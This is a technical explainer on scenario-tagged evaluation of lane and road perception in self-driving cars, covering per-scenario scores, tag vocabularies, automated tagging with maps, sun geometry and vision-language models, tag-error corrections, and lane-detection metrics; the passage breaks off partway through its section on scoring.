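# Scenario-tagged evaluation of lane and road perception in self-driving vehicles

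## What lane and road perception does, and what an overall score leaves out

Lane and road perception is the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that estimates, from cameras and other sensors, where the lanes run, where the road surface ends and how the lanes connect. It is usually a neural network trained on many hours of recorded driving. In scenario-tagged evaluation, people mark stretches of recorded road with labels for the layout, light or weather, such as "split", "glare" or "rain", and then compute the network's score on each label as well as over the whole recording. Each label is called a scenario tag, and the stretch it covers, from a start frame to an end frame, is called a road segment. Highway exits, low sun and bridge shadows take up a small part of most recordings, so a network can do badly on them and still score well overall.

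### What goes in and what comes out

The usual input for lane and road perception is video from one or more cameras. Some vehicles add lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance directly), satellite positioning or a stored map. Cameras work well where the paint contrasts with the road, while lidar gives more direct evidence of curbs, road edges and weakly marked boundaries, according to the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

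Lane detection estimates where lane lines run, as curves either in the camera image or in three dimensions. Road-boundary detection finds the curbs and edges that limit the roadway. Road topology describes how lanes connect, including which lane continues into which and where lanes split, merge or end. A common format is a directed graph, with lanes as the nodes and permitted continuations as the arrows. The graph can be wrong even when the geometry is accurate. Zhao and colleagues point out that a predicted lane may lie close to the true one and still join the wrong branch at an intersection.

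Online map construction combines several of these outputs into a local map that the vehicle builds as it drives. In *NavMapFusion* (2025), the system takes image sequences from the vehicle's cameras and a coarse navigation map. It returns lane dividers, lane boundaries and pedestrian crossings as chains of points, in coordinates with the vehicle at the origin.

### How steering depends on the lane lines

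This dependence is clearest in automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, describe it as lane detection followed by lateral control and then actuation. Their example is OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In the version they describe, a network processes the camera image 20 times a second and outputs the left and right lane lines and a driving path. The software averages that path with the midline between the lane lines. A controller then calculates the steering angle needed to follow the averaged path, and the steering receives commands 100 times a second.

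The controller may depend almost entirely on lane perception. Lee (2026), in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, considers a car with a single front camera, where a neural network supplies only two measurements, the sideways offset from the lane centre and the heading angle. The controller treats road curvature as a disturbance to estimate and cancel. If the network misplaces a lane line, the measured offset will be wrong, and the controller will steer to remove an offset that does not exist.

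A car centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide has a lane line 1.8 metres to either side, and it steers for the midpoint between them. Suppose the network misses the left line but detects the next one over, 5.4 metres to the left. If the software treats that line as the edge of the lane, the midpoint shifts 1.8 metres to the left, and the car steers toward the missed line, which it should be keeping away from. Sato and Chen use this kind of error to argue against the standard accuracy score, which weights every visible lane line equally. Missing the far line instead would have given the same score without harming the steering.

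There is little room for such errors. *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) cites German road-planning rules that leave a vehicle of the maximum permitted width 1.20 metres of sideways play on a motorway and 0.70 metres in town, or half that on each side if the vehicle is centred in its lane. *LSM* also requires the system to detect the lane far enough ahead for the vehicle to stop if the lane ends. This distance is the braking distance plus the distance travelled during the processing delay, plus 10% of the total. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with half a second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it is 99 metres.

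Exits and splits are difficult because a line that has bounded the lane for miles bends away with the ramp, and software that follows it will shift its estimate of the lane's center toward the ramp. Errors there can be fatal, as in the 2018 Tesla crash at a highway split in Mountain View, California.

Some systems do not steer by lane lines. An end-to-end driving model is a learned system that turns sensor data into a planned path, with or without an explicit lane output. comma.ai, which develops OpenPilot, writes in its release notes for *openpilot 0.11* that in 2021 it began shipping models that made no reference to lane lines. The current network still predicts lane lines and road edges, but only for the display. A lane-detection score for such a car measures only the accuracy of what is displayed, so a test of the driving has to score the planned path.

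### Training data, test data and the usual measures

Engineers train a network on a training set, which consists of recorded driving and the correct answers that people have drawn or checked. They keep back a separate test set of the same kind and run the trained network on it. The test score estimates how well the network will do on road it was not trained on.

Scoring starts with matching. A program lays the predicted lane lines over the real ones and counts a real line as found if some prediction lies close enough to it. Recall is the share of real lines that the network found. Precision is the share of predicted lines that are real. Write TP for the matched lines, FN for real lines that the network missed and FP for predicted lines that match nothing real. Then:

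- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A network that draws lines everywhere will have high recall and poor precision, and one that draws only the most obvious lines will have the reverse. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is closer to the lower one. Precision of 0.95 with recall of 0.45 gives an F1 of 0.61, while the ordinary average is 0.70.

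Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here because most of any road scene lies outside the lane in question. *A New Performance Measure and Evaluation Benchmark for Road Detection Algorithms* (Fritsch, Kühnl and Geiger, 2013), which introduced the KITTI road benchmark, included a baseline that ignores the test image and outputs the average of all the lane maps in the training set. In the task of finding the car's own lane on a top-down grid of the road ahead, this baseline classified 92.5% of the cells correctly, against 95.4% for a trained method. Its accuracy was high because many cells were easy to rule out. Precision separated the two much better, at 72.6% for the baseline and 84.0% for the trained method.

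### A gain in recall that contains a loss

Precision, recall and F1 avoid that problem, but they have a similar weakness when most of the test set is easy road. Suppose a test set has 10,000 lane lines, with 94% on ordinary road, 4% in shadow and 2% at splits. The table gives invented figures and counts for an old and a new model.

| Condition | Share of lines | Recall, old | Recall, new | Lines found, old | Lines found, new |
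|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 94% | 0.90 | 0.915 | 8,460 | 8,601 |
| Shadow | 4% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 280 | 280 |
| Split | 2% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 90 | 50 |
| All | 100% | 0.883 | 0.893 | 8,830 | 8,931 |

The new model raises overall recall by one percentage point, but recall at splits falls by 20 points, from 45% to 25%. It finds 141 more lines on ordinary road and 40 fewer at splits, a net gain of 101. An engineer who looks only at the bottom row would miss the drop at splits and ship the new model.

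Even if the new model had missed every line at splits, its overall recall would have been 0.888, still above the old model's 0.883. A gain of less than half a percentage point on ordinary road is enough to offset a 20-point fall at splits in the overall score.

Recall combines in this simple way because its denominator is the number of real lane lines, which is fixed once people have labelled the test set. Let the three conditions contain n1, n2 and n3 real lines, N in all, and let r1, r2 and r3 be the recall on each. The network finds n1 × r1 lines in the first condition, and likewise in the others, so:

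overall recall = (n1/N) × r1 + (n2/N) × r2 + (n3/N) × r3

The overall score weights each per-tag score by the share of real lines that carry the tag. This requires groups that do not overlap, so a line at a split in shadow would have to go into one group or form a fourth. The weights are the same for every model, but they reflect the test set rather than roads in general, and changing them can change the ranking. With 10% of the lines at splits, 4% in shadow and 86% on ordinary road, the old model scores 0.847 and the new one 0.840. The old model scores higher once more than about 7% of the lines are at splits.

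F1 does not average this way because its denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of real lines plus the number of predicted lines, and the number of predicted lines depends on the network. Suppose two conditions have 100 real lines each. On ordinary road, a network finds 90 of them and adds 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.90. In shadow, it finds 50 and adds 150 false ones, for an F1 of 0.33. Weighting these scores by the share of real lines gives an average of 0.62, but the F1 from the pooled counts is 0.56, because the false lines raise the shadow data's share of the denominator to 300 out of 500. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two test groups of unequal size, where the average of the two F1 scores is 73.3% and the F1 of the pooled counts is 79.6%. Reconstructing an overall F1 from per-tag results therefore requires the underlying counts, not just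 the per-tag F1 scores and the shares of real lines.

A missed line is more serious in some places than in others, and an overall score doesn't account for this. Giving common conditions more weight is reasonable as far as frequency goes, provided the test set resembles real driving, but it doesn't reflect the consequences of each error. Zhao and colleagues point out that a small error in the outline of the road may be harmless, whereas a missing stop line can invalidate a whole manoeuvre. Similarly, a car that briefly misses a line on a straight road has a good chance of carrying on correctly, but the same error at a split may decide which side of a barrier it heads for. Engineers need a separate score for splits to weigh those consequences.

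### From road types to scenario tags

The KITTI road benchmark already divided its data in 2013, though only by type of road. Fritsch and colleagues sorted just under 600 images of inner-city driving into three categories: unmarked roads (98 training and 100 test images), marked two-way roads (95 and 96) and marked multi-lane roads (96 and 94). They also defined a combined set called URBAN, and other researchers could test a method on any one category or on all of them. The paper's results for road area used the combined set. Its results for the car's own lane used only the marked two-way roads, because the lane was too hard to define consistently in the other two categories. The paper mentions that strong sun and shadows made some images hard for the algorithms, but the categories did not separate images by lighting.

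*Driverseat* (Rajpurkar, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Stanford University, sets out the fuller method, with tags for light and weather as well as road layout. It followed work on a lane detector that looked very good on its overall score. Earlier that year, an overlapping team had trained a neural network on highway recordings from the San Francisco Bay Area and tested it on 22 video clips, about 50 minutes of driving (Huval, Wang and colleagues, 2015, *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning on Highway Driving*). For each image they checked four lane boundaries, the two of the car's own lane (the ego lane) and the outer boundary of each neighbouring lane, at 5-metre steps from 15 to 80 metres ahead. A prediction counted as correct if it lay within half a metre of the true boundary. For the ego lane, the F1 score was 100%, the maximum, up to 50 metres. Recall began to fall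 quickly beyond 65 metres, mainly because the lane markings were by then too narrow for the camera's resolution. That is well short of the 99 metres in the stopping example above.

Driverseat is a web system for adding human judgement to a network of this design. Annotators use RoadEdit, one of its two parts, to draw the correct lane boundaries. Software first estimates the ego-lane boundaries from the car's recorded track and a three-dimensional map of the road, then copies them sideways, one lane width at a time, to estimate the neighbouring lanes. The copying fails where lanes split or merge, so annotators have to fork, extend, join or delete lines by hand. A lane detector is likely to struggle in the same places, so a test that relied on the automatic labels would have scored the network against wrong labels there.

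In the second part, TagEval, an annotator tags a recorded drive using a virtual 3D view of the road and the original camera images. The 3D view gives better clues about the road and lane layout, and the camera images show the light and weather. The annotator picks a start and end frame, then chooses an existing category for that stretch or creates a new one. The paper lists splits, merges and bridges as tags for the road, shadows and facing the sun for the light, and rain and snow for the weather. Unlike KITTI's categories, this arrangement allows several tags on one stretch of road.

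Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the network on most of their labelled highway data and held out the rest for evaluation. Annotators tagged segments of the held-out data by scenario. The team then compared the network's predictions with the correct lane boundaries, computing precision and recall over a range of distances, and repeated the calculation on the images from each tagged scenario. They did this so they could collect more data for the conditions where the network performed poorly.

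Exit ramps were a clear weakness for the network. It often missed the new lane as it emerged, and it had trouble with the leftmost lanes at occasional left-side exits. The weakness showed mainly in the scores for the lane splitting off, next to the car's own lane (the ego lane). A test of the ego lane alone could have missed it, even with every exit tagged.

The hardest conditions for the ego lane were shadows and changes of pavement, where the road surface changes colour or texture. In these conditions, the network tended to mistake reflective patches on the road for lane markings. Shadows also lowered the scores for the adjacent lanes.

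Close to the car, the network performed about as well on curves as it did in general, although the team had expected curves to hurt it. Performance then declined rapidly with distance. A single score for "curve", averaged over all distances, would have mixed a good result with a bad one, much as the overall score mixes easy roads with hard ones. The decline matters because the far part of the lane on a bend is where the car will need to turn next.

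The paper also mentions that an early version of the detector performed poorly when facing the sun. Its training data came from California highways that run north and south. Cars on these roads seldom have a low sun straight ahead, so the likely cause is that the data had too few examples of driving into the sun, although the paper does not report a separate test of that explanation.

These results are limited evidence about lane detectors in general, because Rajpurkar and colleagues tested one network, on highways in one state. They presented the measurements as graphs, without a table of scores, and did not state in the text how many segments carried each tag. Readers can therefore see which conditions were hard, but cannot judge how much of a difference between two conditions might be due to chance. The evaluation covered off-ramps, curves, shadows and pavement changes, but gave no results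 for other conditions the tool was built to tag, including merges, bridges, rain, snow and, apart from the remark about the early version, driving into the sun. The paper also does not say that its held-out segments were the clips behind the earlier 100% score, so the two results do not establish that the perfect score concealed failures on the same stretch of road. They do show that a network design with an excellent overall result on highways had particular weaknesses there, and that people could find them with a fairly simple tagging tool. Larger public benchmarks with scenario labels, including CULane in 2018 and OpenLane in 2022, came later.

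## Choosing the scenarios and tagging the road

The results of an evaluation depend on which scenarios are tagged. Rajpurkar and colleagues could measure their network's weakness at exit ramps because annotators had tagged the exit ramps. To choose tags, developers usually start from the conditions the vehicle has to work in, past crashes, known sensor weaknesses and the manoeuvres the vehicle must carry out.

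### Where the tags come from

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is built for, including roads, weather, light and speeds. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification better known as PAS 1883, lists attributes for describing it. One of its sample ODDs allows motorways and main roads but not minor roads, and requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. A team testing that system could leave single-track roads off its tag list. The specification also requires a developer who names only a general attribute to comply with everything listed beneath it. An ODD that allows "rainfall" without a limit therefore includes cloudbursts, which the team would add to its tag list.

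Crash records show where driving has gone wrong. The US Department of Transportation published a typology of pre-crash scenarios in 2007, and the lane-detection benchmark LanEvil++ also draws on crash records. But most of these records describe human drivers, who rarely mistake a seam in the asphalt for a lane line, so a list of scenarios based on their crashes will probably leave out seams.

Knowing how the sensors work fills some of that gap. Cameras have trouble with shadows, changes of pavement and low sun. Khastgir adds mirages, whose reflections from the road surface can mislead a sensor. The safety standard ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering conditions" for conditions that set off hazardous behaviour in a system with no broken part.

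The manoeuvres determine what the network has to recognise in each scenario. *Towards Scenario- and Capability-Driven Dataset Development and Evaluation* (Grün, Nolte and Maurer, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle without a stored map coming up behind a mail van parked in its lane. In one version, paint marks every lane and the next lane is empty. In the other, only a curb marks the far edge of the next lane, and traffic hides the curb. Grün and colleagues divide the scenario into two manoeuvres, following the lane and changing lanes. They draw a graph that leads from each manoeuvre to the capabilities it needs, and from those to the things on the road that the network must recognise.

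Lane following needs only one visible boundary to estimate the distance to the lane's centre. Changing lanes requires information about whether there is a lane beside the vehicle, how wide it is, which way its traffic runs and whether the law allows crossing the line. The network therefore has to distinguish solid lines from broken ones and traffic lanes from bike lanes or rows of parking spaces, recognise curbs, and infer lanes hidden behind other vehicles.

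Grün and colleagues compared these requirements with the labels in 14 lane datasets released between 2008 and 2021, and none of the datasets met them all. Only six recorded the type of boundary. Only BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 short driving videos, gave any information on driving direction, and only indirectly, by marking neighbouring areas that the car could also use. Larger datasets did not necessarily have more detailed labels. The largest, Jiqing Expressway, has 210,610 images, but they were all recorded on one road on one largely clear August day, and their labels don't include boundary type. A computer-generated dataset had some of the most complete labels.

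These gaps limit which tags are worth attaching. A team can tag every stretch of road where a curb is the only edge, but it can't score the network there unless someone has labelled the curbs. The review used a single example and did not check the accuracy of the existing labels, so a fuller set of scenarios would probably reveal more gaps.

### Trees of tags

A flat list of tags soon becomes hard to manage. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) arranges tags in trees, with general terms at the top and specific ones below. Separate trees cover road users and their actions, the road and fixed objects, and weather and light. Testers can choose a tag near the top of a tree for a varied set of cases, or one further down for a narrower set. The paper also distinguishes a scenario, which describes one situation in numbers, from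 a scenario category, which describes a group of situations in words. For example, "lead vehicle braking" is a category, and one car slowing from 100 to 60 km/h in four seconds would be a scenario within it.

The simplest way to define a category is to list its tags, for example a straight road with the vehicle driving forward. When several vehicles are involved, de Gelder and Op den Camp group the tags by vehicle, so that "turning right" belongs to the oncoming car and "going straight" to the car under test. Sometimes the order of the tags also matters. In "cut in at merging lanes", the other car's tag changes from "no leader" to "leader" as it moves in front. Evaluating lane perception mostly requires the tag trees for the road, weather and light, but traffic matters too because a car that cuts in also hides the lane lines.

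Categories may overlap, which de Gelder and Op den Camp see as an advantage over older crash typologies. A split in shadow can count under "split", under "shadow" and under the combination. However, *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) makes tags at the same level of one tree mutually exclusive, so a road cannot be two road types at once. This works for a single moment but can fail over a longer period. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's example, a traffic light turns from green to amber during a scenario, so the scenario carries both tags.

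### Shared vocabularies

If one team's "heavy rain" is another's "rain", their per-tag scores can't be compared. PAS 1883, an early attempt at a common vocabulary, has three top-level categories: scenery (roads, junctions, bridges, tunnels), environmental conditions (weather, light, airborne particles, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, drew on PAS 1883. The British standards body, BSI, has since reissued PAS 1883 as a guide to applying ISO 34503 (BSI, 2025).

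ISO 34503 describes where a vehicle may operate. A companion standard, ISO 34504, covers sorting test scenarios into categories with tags. ASAM OpenLABEL, from an industry standards association, is mainly a file format. It specifies how to write labels and scenario tags, including the range of frames each tag applies to, so that different software can read them.

A standard vocabulary may lack the tags that matter most for lane perception. The 2020 version of PAS 1883 lists slip roads and several kinds of junction but has no entry for the point where one lane becomes two. It allows users to add attributes, and a lane-perception team would have to add that one.

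### How fine to make the tags

"Rain" covers conditions that affect a camera in different ways. Falling drops blur the view, water on the road reflects light and can hide the paint, and spray from a truck may block the view altogether. PAS 1883 suggests five classes of rainfall: light (under 2.5 millimetres an hour), moderate (up to 7.6), heavy (up to 50), violent (up to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). It lists wet roads, standing water and flooding separately, as road surface conditions, and has no entry for spray from other vehicles.

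Even five classes may be too coarse. One ODD in the specification, for a trial in a London park, allows rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. That limit lies inside the "heavy" class, so a score for "heavy rain" would combine results from rain the vehicle must handle and rain outside its ODD.

Finer tags leave less data under each. Ten hours of recording with rain 5% of the time contain 30 minutes of rain. Dividing those minutes by five intensities and three states of the road surface gives 15 groups averaging two minutes each, and some will be empty. A sensible compromise is to store the measured rainfall in millimetres an hour and group the data only when computing scores. The team can report on "rain" now and split it by intensity when it has more recordings.

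Tags should also separate causes, such as low sun, from their effects, such as a washed-out image. If a team selects test data by washed-out images, it picks only stretches where the image is already degraded, so the network will almost certainly score poorly, and the score won't show how well it handles low sun in general. The selection also depends on the camera. A better camera produces fewer washed-out images, so the old and new scores would cover different stretches of road. Selecting by the sun's position avoids this because it is the same for both cameras.

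Effect tags are still useful for diagnosis. If recall in the low-sun data falls only where the image is washed out, a better camera might solve the problem. If recall also falls in clear images, the network may be confusing long shadows with lane lines.

Recent tagging schemes do not always distinguish falling rain from a wet road. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) instructs a model to label a scene "rainy" if rain is falling, the road is wet and reflective, there are puddles, or the wipers are on. A wet road therefore gets the same tag whether or not rain is falling.

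### Tagging by hand, map, sun and weather record

People can attach any tag they can recognise, as annotators did with TagEval, and they can judge situations that no sensor measures. However, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that tagging a large image collection by hand is often infeasible because of the time and money required.

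Splits, merges and bridges stay in one place, so a map can supply their locations. Software matches the vehicle's recorded track to a road on the map, finds the points where that road divides or passes over another, and tags the frames within a chosen distance. De Gelder and Op den Camp take their road types from OpenStreetMap, a free map built by volunteers, which also records bridges and motorway exits. Errors come from outdated maps and from satellite positions that are a few metres off, enough to match a car on the motorway to the ramp beside it. Bridges need care because two roads share the same coordinates. A bridge's shadow falls on the road underneath, so "on a bridge" and "under a bridge" should be separate tags.

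For glare, the team can calculate where the sun was. The place, date and time give the sun's elevation above the horizon and its compass direction (azimuth), and the vehicle's log gives its heading. For a level camera facing forwards, the angle between the camera's axis and the sun follows from:

cos(angle) = cos(elevation) × cos(azimuth − heading)

If a car is heading due west, at 270 degrees, and the sun is 10 degrees high at an azimuth of 285 degrees, the angle between the car's heading and the sun is 18 degrees. This puts the sun inside the view of most front cameras. The team might tag every segment where the angle is under 25 degrees, after checking that limit against its own lens. The calculation also has to include the road's slope, because the camera tilts up on a climb. The team could run the same calculation on the training data to find how often it includes a low sun ahead.

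This method finds segments where glare is possible. Clouds, hills and buildings may block the sun, so either a person or a model has to check the image, or the tag should read "low sun ahead" instead of "glare". The calculation also misses glare from oncoming headlights, which de Gelder and Op den Camp put in the same branch of their tree as sun glare. For night driving, they chose to describe the light in words because measurements varied so much. At one street-lit junction, the light level varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000 depending on the position under the lamp.

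Weather records are easy to obtain but imprecise. Khastgir warns that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than the nearest gauge recorded. Records also measure rainfall but not the state of the road, which may stay wet for an hour after a shower. They therefore work best as a first filter to find drives that probably had rain, before someone looks at the video.

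Manoeuvres can be identified from the vehicle's own data. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes software that first tags each vehicle's activities over time, with events marking the start and end of each activity, and then searches the tags for the combinations that define a scenario.

### Tagging with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text, so a team can ask it for any tag without training it on examples (zero-shot tagging). In tests in 2025 and 2026, these models did well on some tags and badly on others.

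For *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models for Automated Vehicles*, Elhenawy, Ashqar and colleagues (2025) gave four models 5,006 frames from Honda's driving dataset, taken at one frame per second, and asked each to fill in 21 attributes, including weather, road surface and merges. GPT-4o, the largest, did best on average, though the three smaller models were not far behind. The paper presents the scores only in charts. The researchers also combined the models' answers by voting. Compared with GPT-4o alone, this raised precision for weather and three-way intersections but lowered it for pedestrian crossings and for "Merge Gore on Left", the wedge of road where a lane joins from the left. If most of the models get a merge wrong, the combined answer will be wrong too.

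*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger set of tags, 232 concepts drawn partly from ISO 34503, with ten images for each. It measures how often a model names the right concept. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when given a plain list of all 232 labels. Recall rose to 0.73 with five separate prompts, one each for signs, markings, scenery, weather and difficult conditions, and instructions to reason step by step. When the model had to choose the type of road first and then only from labels that fit that type, recall was 0.22 because an early mistake ruled out the right answer, which is a risk for other schemes that tag one level at a time.

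With the best prompt, recall for road markings was 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and recall for weather was similar. The results would probably be worse on ordinary footage, because Ünal and colleagues chose images that showed each concept clearly, mostly by day. This test also measured only recall, so wrong tags did not lower a model's score.

*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a tagging system that runs on one consumer graphics card. An object detector first lists possible objects, including those detected with only 15% confidence. Three vision-language models each use this list and the images from the three front cameras to fill in a form covering weather, light, road layout, traffic and risk. A fourth model compares the forms and writes three candidate answers. A fixed scoring rule then picks one, with a heavy penalty for objects that nothing else supports.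 The process takes about a minute per frame.

On 108 difficult frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the system reached a precision of 0.712 and a recall of 0.966. CLIP, a much faster model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, had similar precision (0.683) but found fewer than half of the tags (0.475). Most of the gain in recall came from Qwen3-VL, which reached 0.932 with the detector's list and took half as long as the full system.

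However, Guillen-Perez's annotators made the reference answers by correcting forms that already contained the system's answers. Any mistake they overlooked counted as correct, so the scores are probably too high. The results by category are also hard to reconcile with the pooled figures, since recall is below 0.966 in every category listed except adverse weather, at 0.97. The form has entries for merges but none for lane splits, and the results by category cover neither, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system tags road layout.

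Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested only weather tagging against independent labels. They drew 800 frames from a dataset recorded in northern Europe, 100 for each combination of four weather conditions and two times of day. The table shows the percentage that Qwen3-VL-8B labelled correctly, counting "fog" as correct for both light and dense fog.

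| Condition | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

Two other models did even worse on light fog at night, with 4% and 5%. Of the 200 clear frames, Qwen3-VL-8B labelled 53 as snow, and in 47 of those it also described the road as covered in snow. The model may have applied the label to snow on the ground, while the annotators used it only for falling snow. A definition that separates the weather from its effect on the road might remove many of these errors.

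*Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) found a similar pattern on highways. Its model recognised every snowy scene and over 90% of the clear ones, but labelled some rainy scenes clear when the signs of rain were faint. The error rates in all of these tests are probably out of date, because the tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and much stronger ones are now available. A team should test its chosen model on its own recordings, including plenty of night frames and frames with only faint signs of the weather.

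### Frame tags and segment tags

Vision-language models mostly tag single frames, while tags from people and maps tend to cover stretches of road. Converting one into the other introduces errors. If a tag covers a 20-second recording but the roadworks are in view for only eight seconds, the tag is wrong for 60% of the frames. Guillen-Perez applied nuScenes's own scene descriptions to individual frames and measured a precision of 0.406.

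The opposite mistake is to tag a whole segment from one frame. *M4World* (2026) takes the weather and time of day for each clip from its first frame when preparing training data for a video-generating model. This is reasonable for short clips, since weather seldom changes in ten seconds. But the paper also uses clips lasting about a minute, in which a car could enter a tunnel or turn into the sun, so glare, shadow and road layout need tags with their own start and end times.

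Frame tags also lose the order of events. The Honda dataset distinguishes approaching, entering and passing a feature, but Elhenawy and colleagues reduced these stages to a yes or no because their models saw one frame at a time. For lanes, the approach may matter most. A car at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in three seconds, yet a network that detects a split only at the last moment would score well if the tag began at the split. A practical method is to tag frames, join neighbouring frames with the same tag into a segment, ignore gaps shorter than about a second, and extend segments at splits back to the distance at which the vehicle needs the information.

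### What wrong tags do to a score

Suppose a network's recall is 0.60 in glare and 0.90 elsewhere, and 80% of the segments tagged "glare" really have glare. If all segments have the same number of lane lines, then:

measured recall = 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.66

Segments wrongly tagged as having glare are easy ones, so they make the weakness look smaller. The glare segments that the tagger misses also lower recall in the comparison group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments have glare, and recall is 0.60 with glare and 0.90 without it. If the tagger marks 100 segments and gets 80 right, the other 20 glare segments are among the 900 untagged ones and lower their recall to 0.893. The measured gap is then 23 points, while the true gap is 30.

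Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a correction for this. Let T and U be the measured recall on tagged and untagged segments, p the share of tagged segments that have glare, and q the share of untagged segments that do not. Then:

true recall in glare = (q × T − (1 − p) × U) / (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.80 and q = 880/900, the formula gives 0.60, which is correct. The formula assumes that tagging errors are unrelated to perception errors, so that the network does equally well on the glare the tagger found and the glare it missed, and equally well on glare-free segments with and without a wrong tag.

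In experiments that used CLIP as the tagger, Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. Trouble is to be expected when the tagger and the lane network use the same camera image, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Throughout the table, the tagger's true recall in glare is 0.60, and only the set of 20 glare segments it misses changes.

| Glare the tagger misses | Recall, glare found | Recall, glare missed | Measured | After correction |
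|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mild | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Severe | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

A tagger that misses mild glare leaves the harder cases in the tagged set, so the correction makes the network look worse than it is. The last row shows the dangerous case, where the image is so washed out that the tagger cannot recognise the scene. The worst failures then end up among the untagged data, and the corrected score is still ten points too high. Tags based on the sun's position avoid this problem because they do not depend on the image.

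False tags are a particular problem for rare conditions. Suppose glare affects 2% of segments, and a tagger finds 90% of them but also tags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 segments, it tags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, so only 27% of its tags are right, and recall measured on the segments tagged "glare" is 0.82. A tagger's precision on a test set full of difficult scenes is therefore a poor guide to its precision in ordinary driving. The Semantic-Drive test, for instance, included only 21 frames of nominal scenes without a listed hazard.

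### Checking the tags

The check starts with a written definition for each tag, including where a segment begins and ends. Two people then tag the same random sample without seeing each other's work. The percentage of segments on which they agree is misleading for rare tags. If each person tags a random 5% of segments as glare, they will still agree on about 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither used the tag.

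Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for the careless pair above and 1 for perfect agreement. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a study of how models interpret images of physical processes, had two people label 120 examples. They agreed on 86%. Chance agreement was 50%, so kappa was 0.72, which researchers commonly call substantial. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. For road segments, the team should also compare start and end frames, since two people can agree that there is a split but choose starting points 90 metres apart. A low kappa usually means the definition needs work, and the team should fix it before tagging the rest.

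If annotators correct a model's suggestions, as in Semantic-Drive, the team needs to know how much the suggestions influence them. *AgroGround* (2026), a study of crop images, shows how to test this. Its second annotator saw the model's proposals on a random half of 500 images but not on the other half. If annotators agree with the model much more on the first half, they are accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves.

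These checks can still miss glare that never received a tag, so the team also has to audit the untagged data. Suppose a tagger has marked 500 of 10,000 segments, and 400 of those tags are correct. Reviewers check 300 random segments from the 9,500 without a tag and find glare in six, or 2%. That suggests the tagger missed about 190 segments and found about 68% of those with glare. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the true share found could be from about 50% to 85%.

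The audit is more efficient if the team samples more heavily where misses are likely. For glare, the team can sample extra segments in which the sun was low and ahead but the tagger gave no glare tag, then weight the results so that these segments do not skew the estimate. Once it has enough missed segments, it can run the lane network on them and compare recall with that on the glare segments the tagger found. If recall is much lower on the missed segments, as in the last row of the table above, the team should retag the data before publishing a score for glare.

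## Scoring lane and road output in each scenario

Once the tags are reliable, a team can compute any measure on the data under each tag. The choice of measure matters most at places like exits, where one missed lane can halve a model's score under one measure and not change it under another.

### Lane lines in the image and in metres

The oldest of the common measures comes from a 2017 challenge run by TuSimple, a self-driving truck company. Annotators mark where each lane line crosses a set of horizontal image rows, spaced 10 pixels apart. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true point in its row, and:

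accuracy = correct points / marked points

A line counts as found if more than 85% of its points are correct, and precision, recall and F1 are computed from the number of lines found. Sato and Chen object that neither the 20-pixel threshold nor the 85% threshold has any justification.

Perspective makes both limits looser far from the car. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 20 pixels correspond to 20 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and to 1 metre at 50 metres. If that camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the stretch from 5 metres ahead to the horizon covers about 30 marked rows, and only four are more than 35 metres away. A predicted line could be wrong in all four and still count as found, with an accuracy of 87%.

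The CULane benchmark compares areas. Its scoring program draws the true and predicted lines as strips 30 pixels wide, then divides the area they share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU), and a prediction usually counts as correct above 0.5. For two parallel strips whose centres are d pixels apart:

IoU = (30 − d) / (30 + d)

A cutoff of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of 10 pixels. Sato and Chen consider the method almost equivalent to TuSimple's, and it has the same problem with distant road, which takes up very little of the strip.

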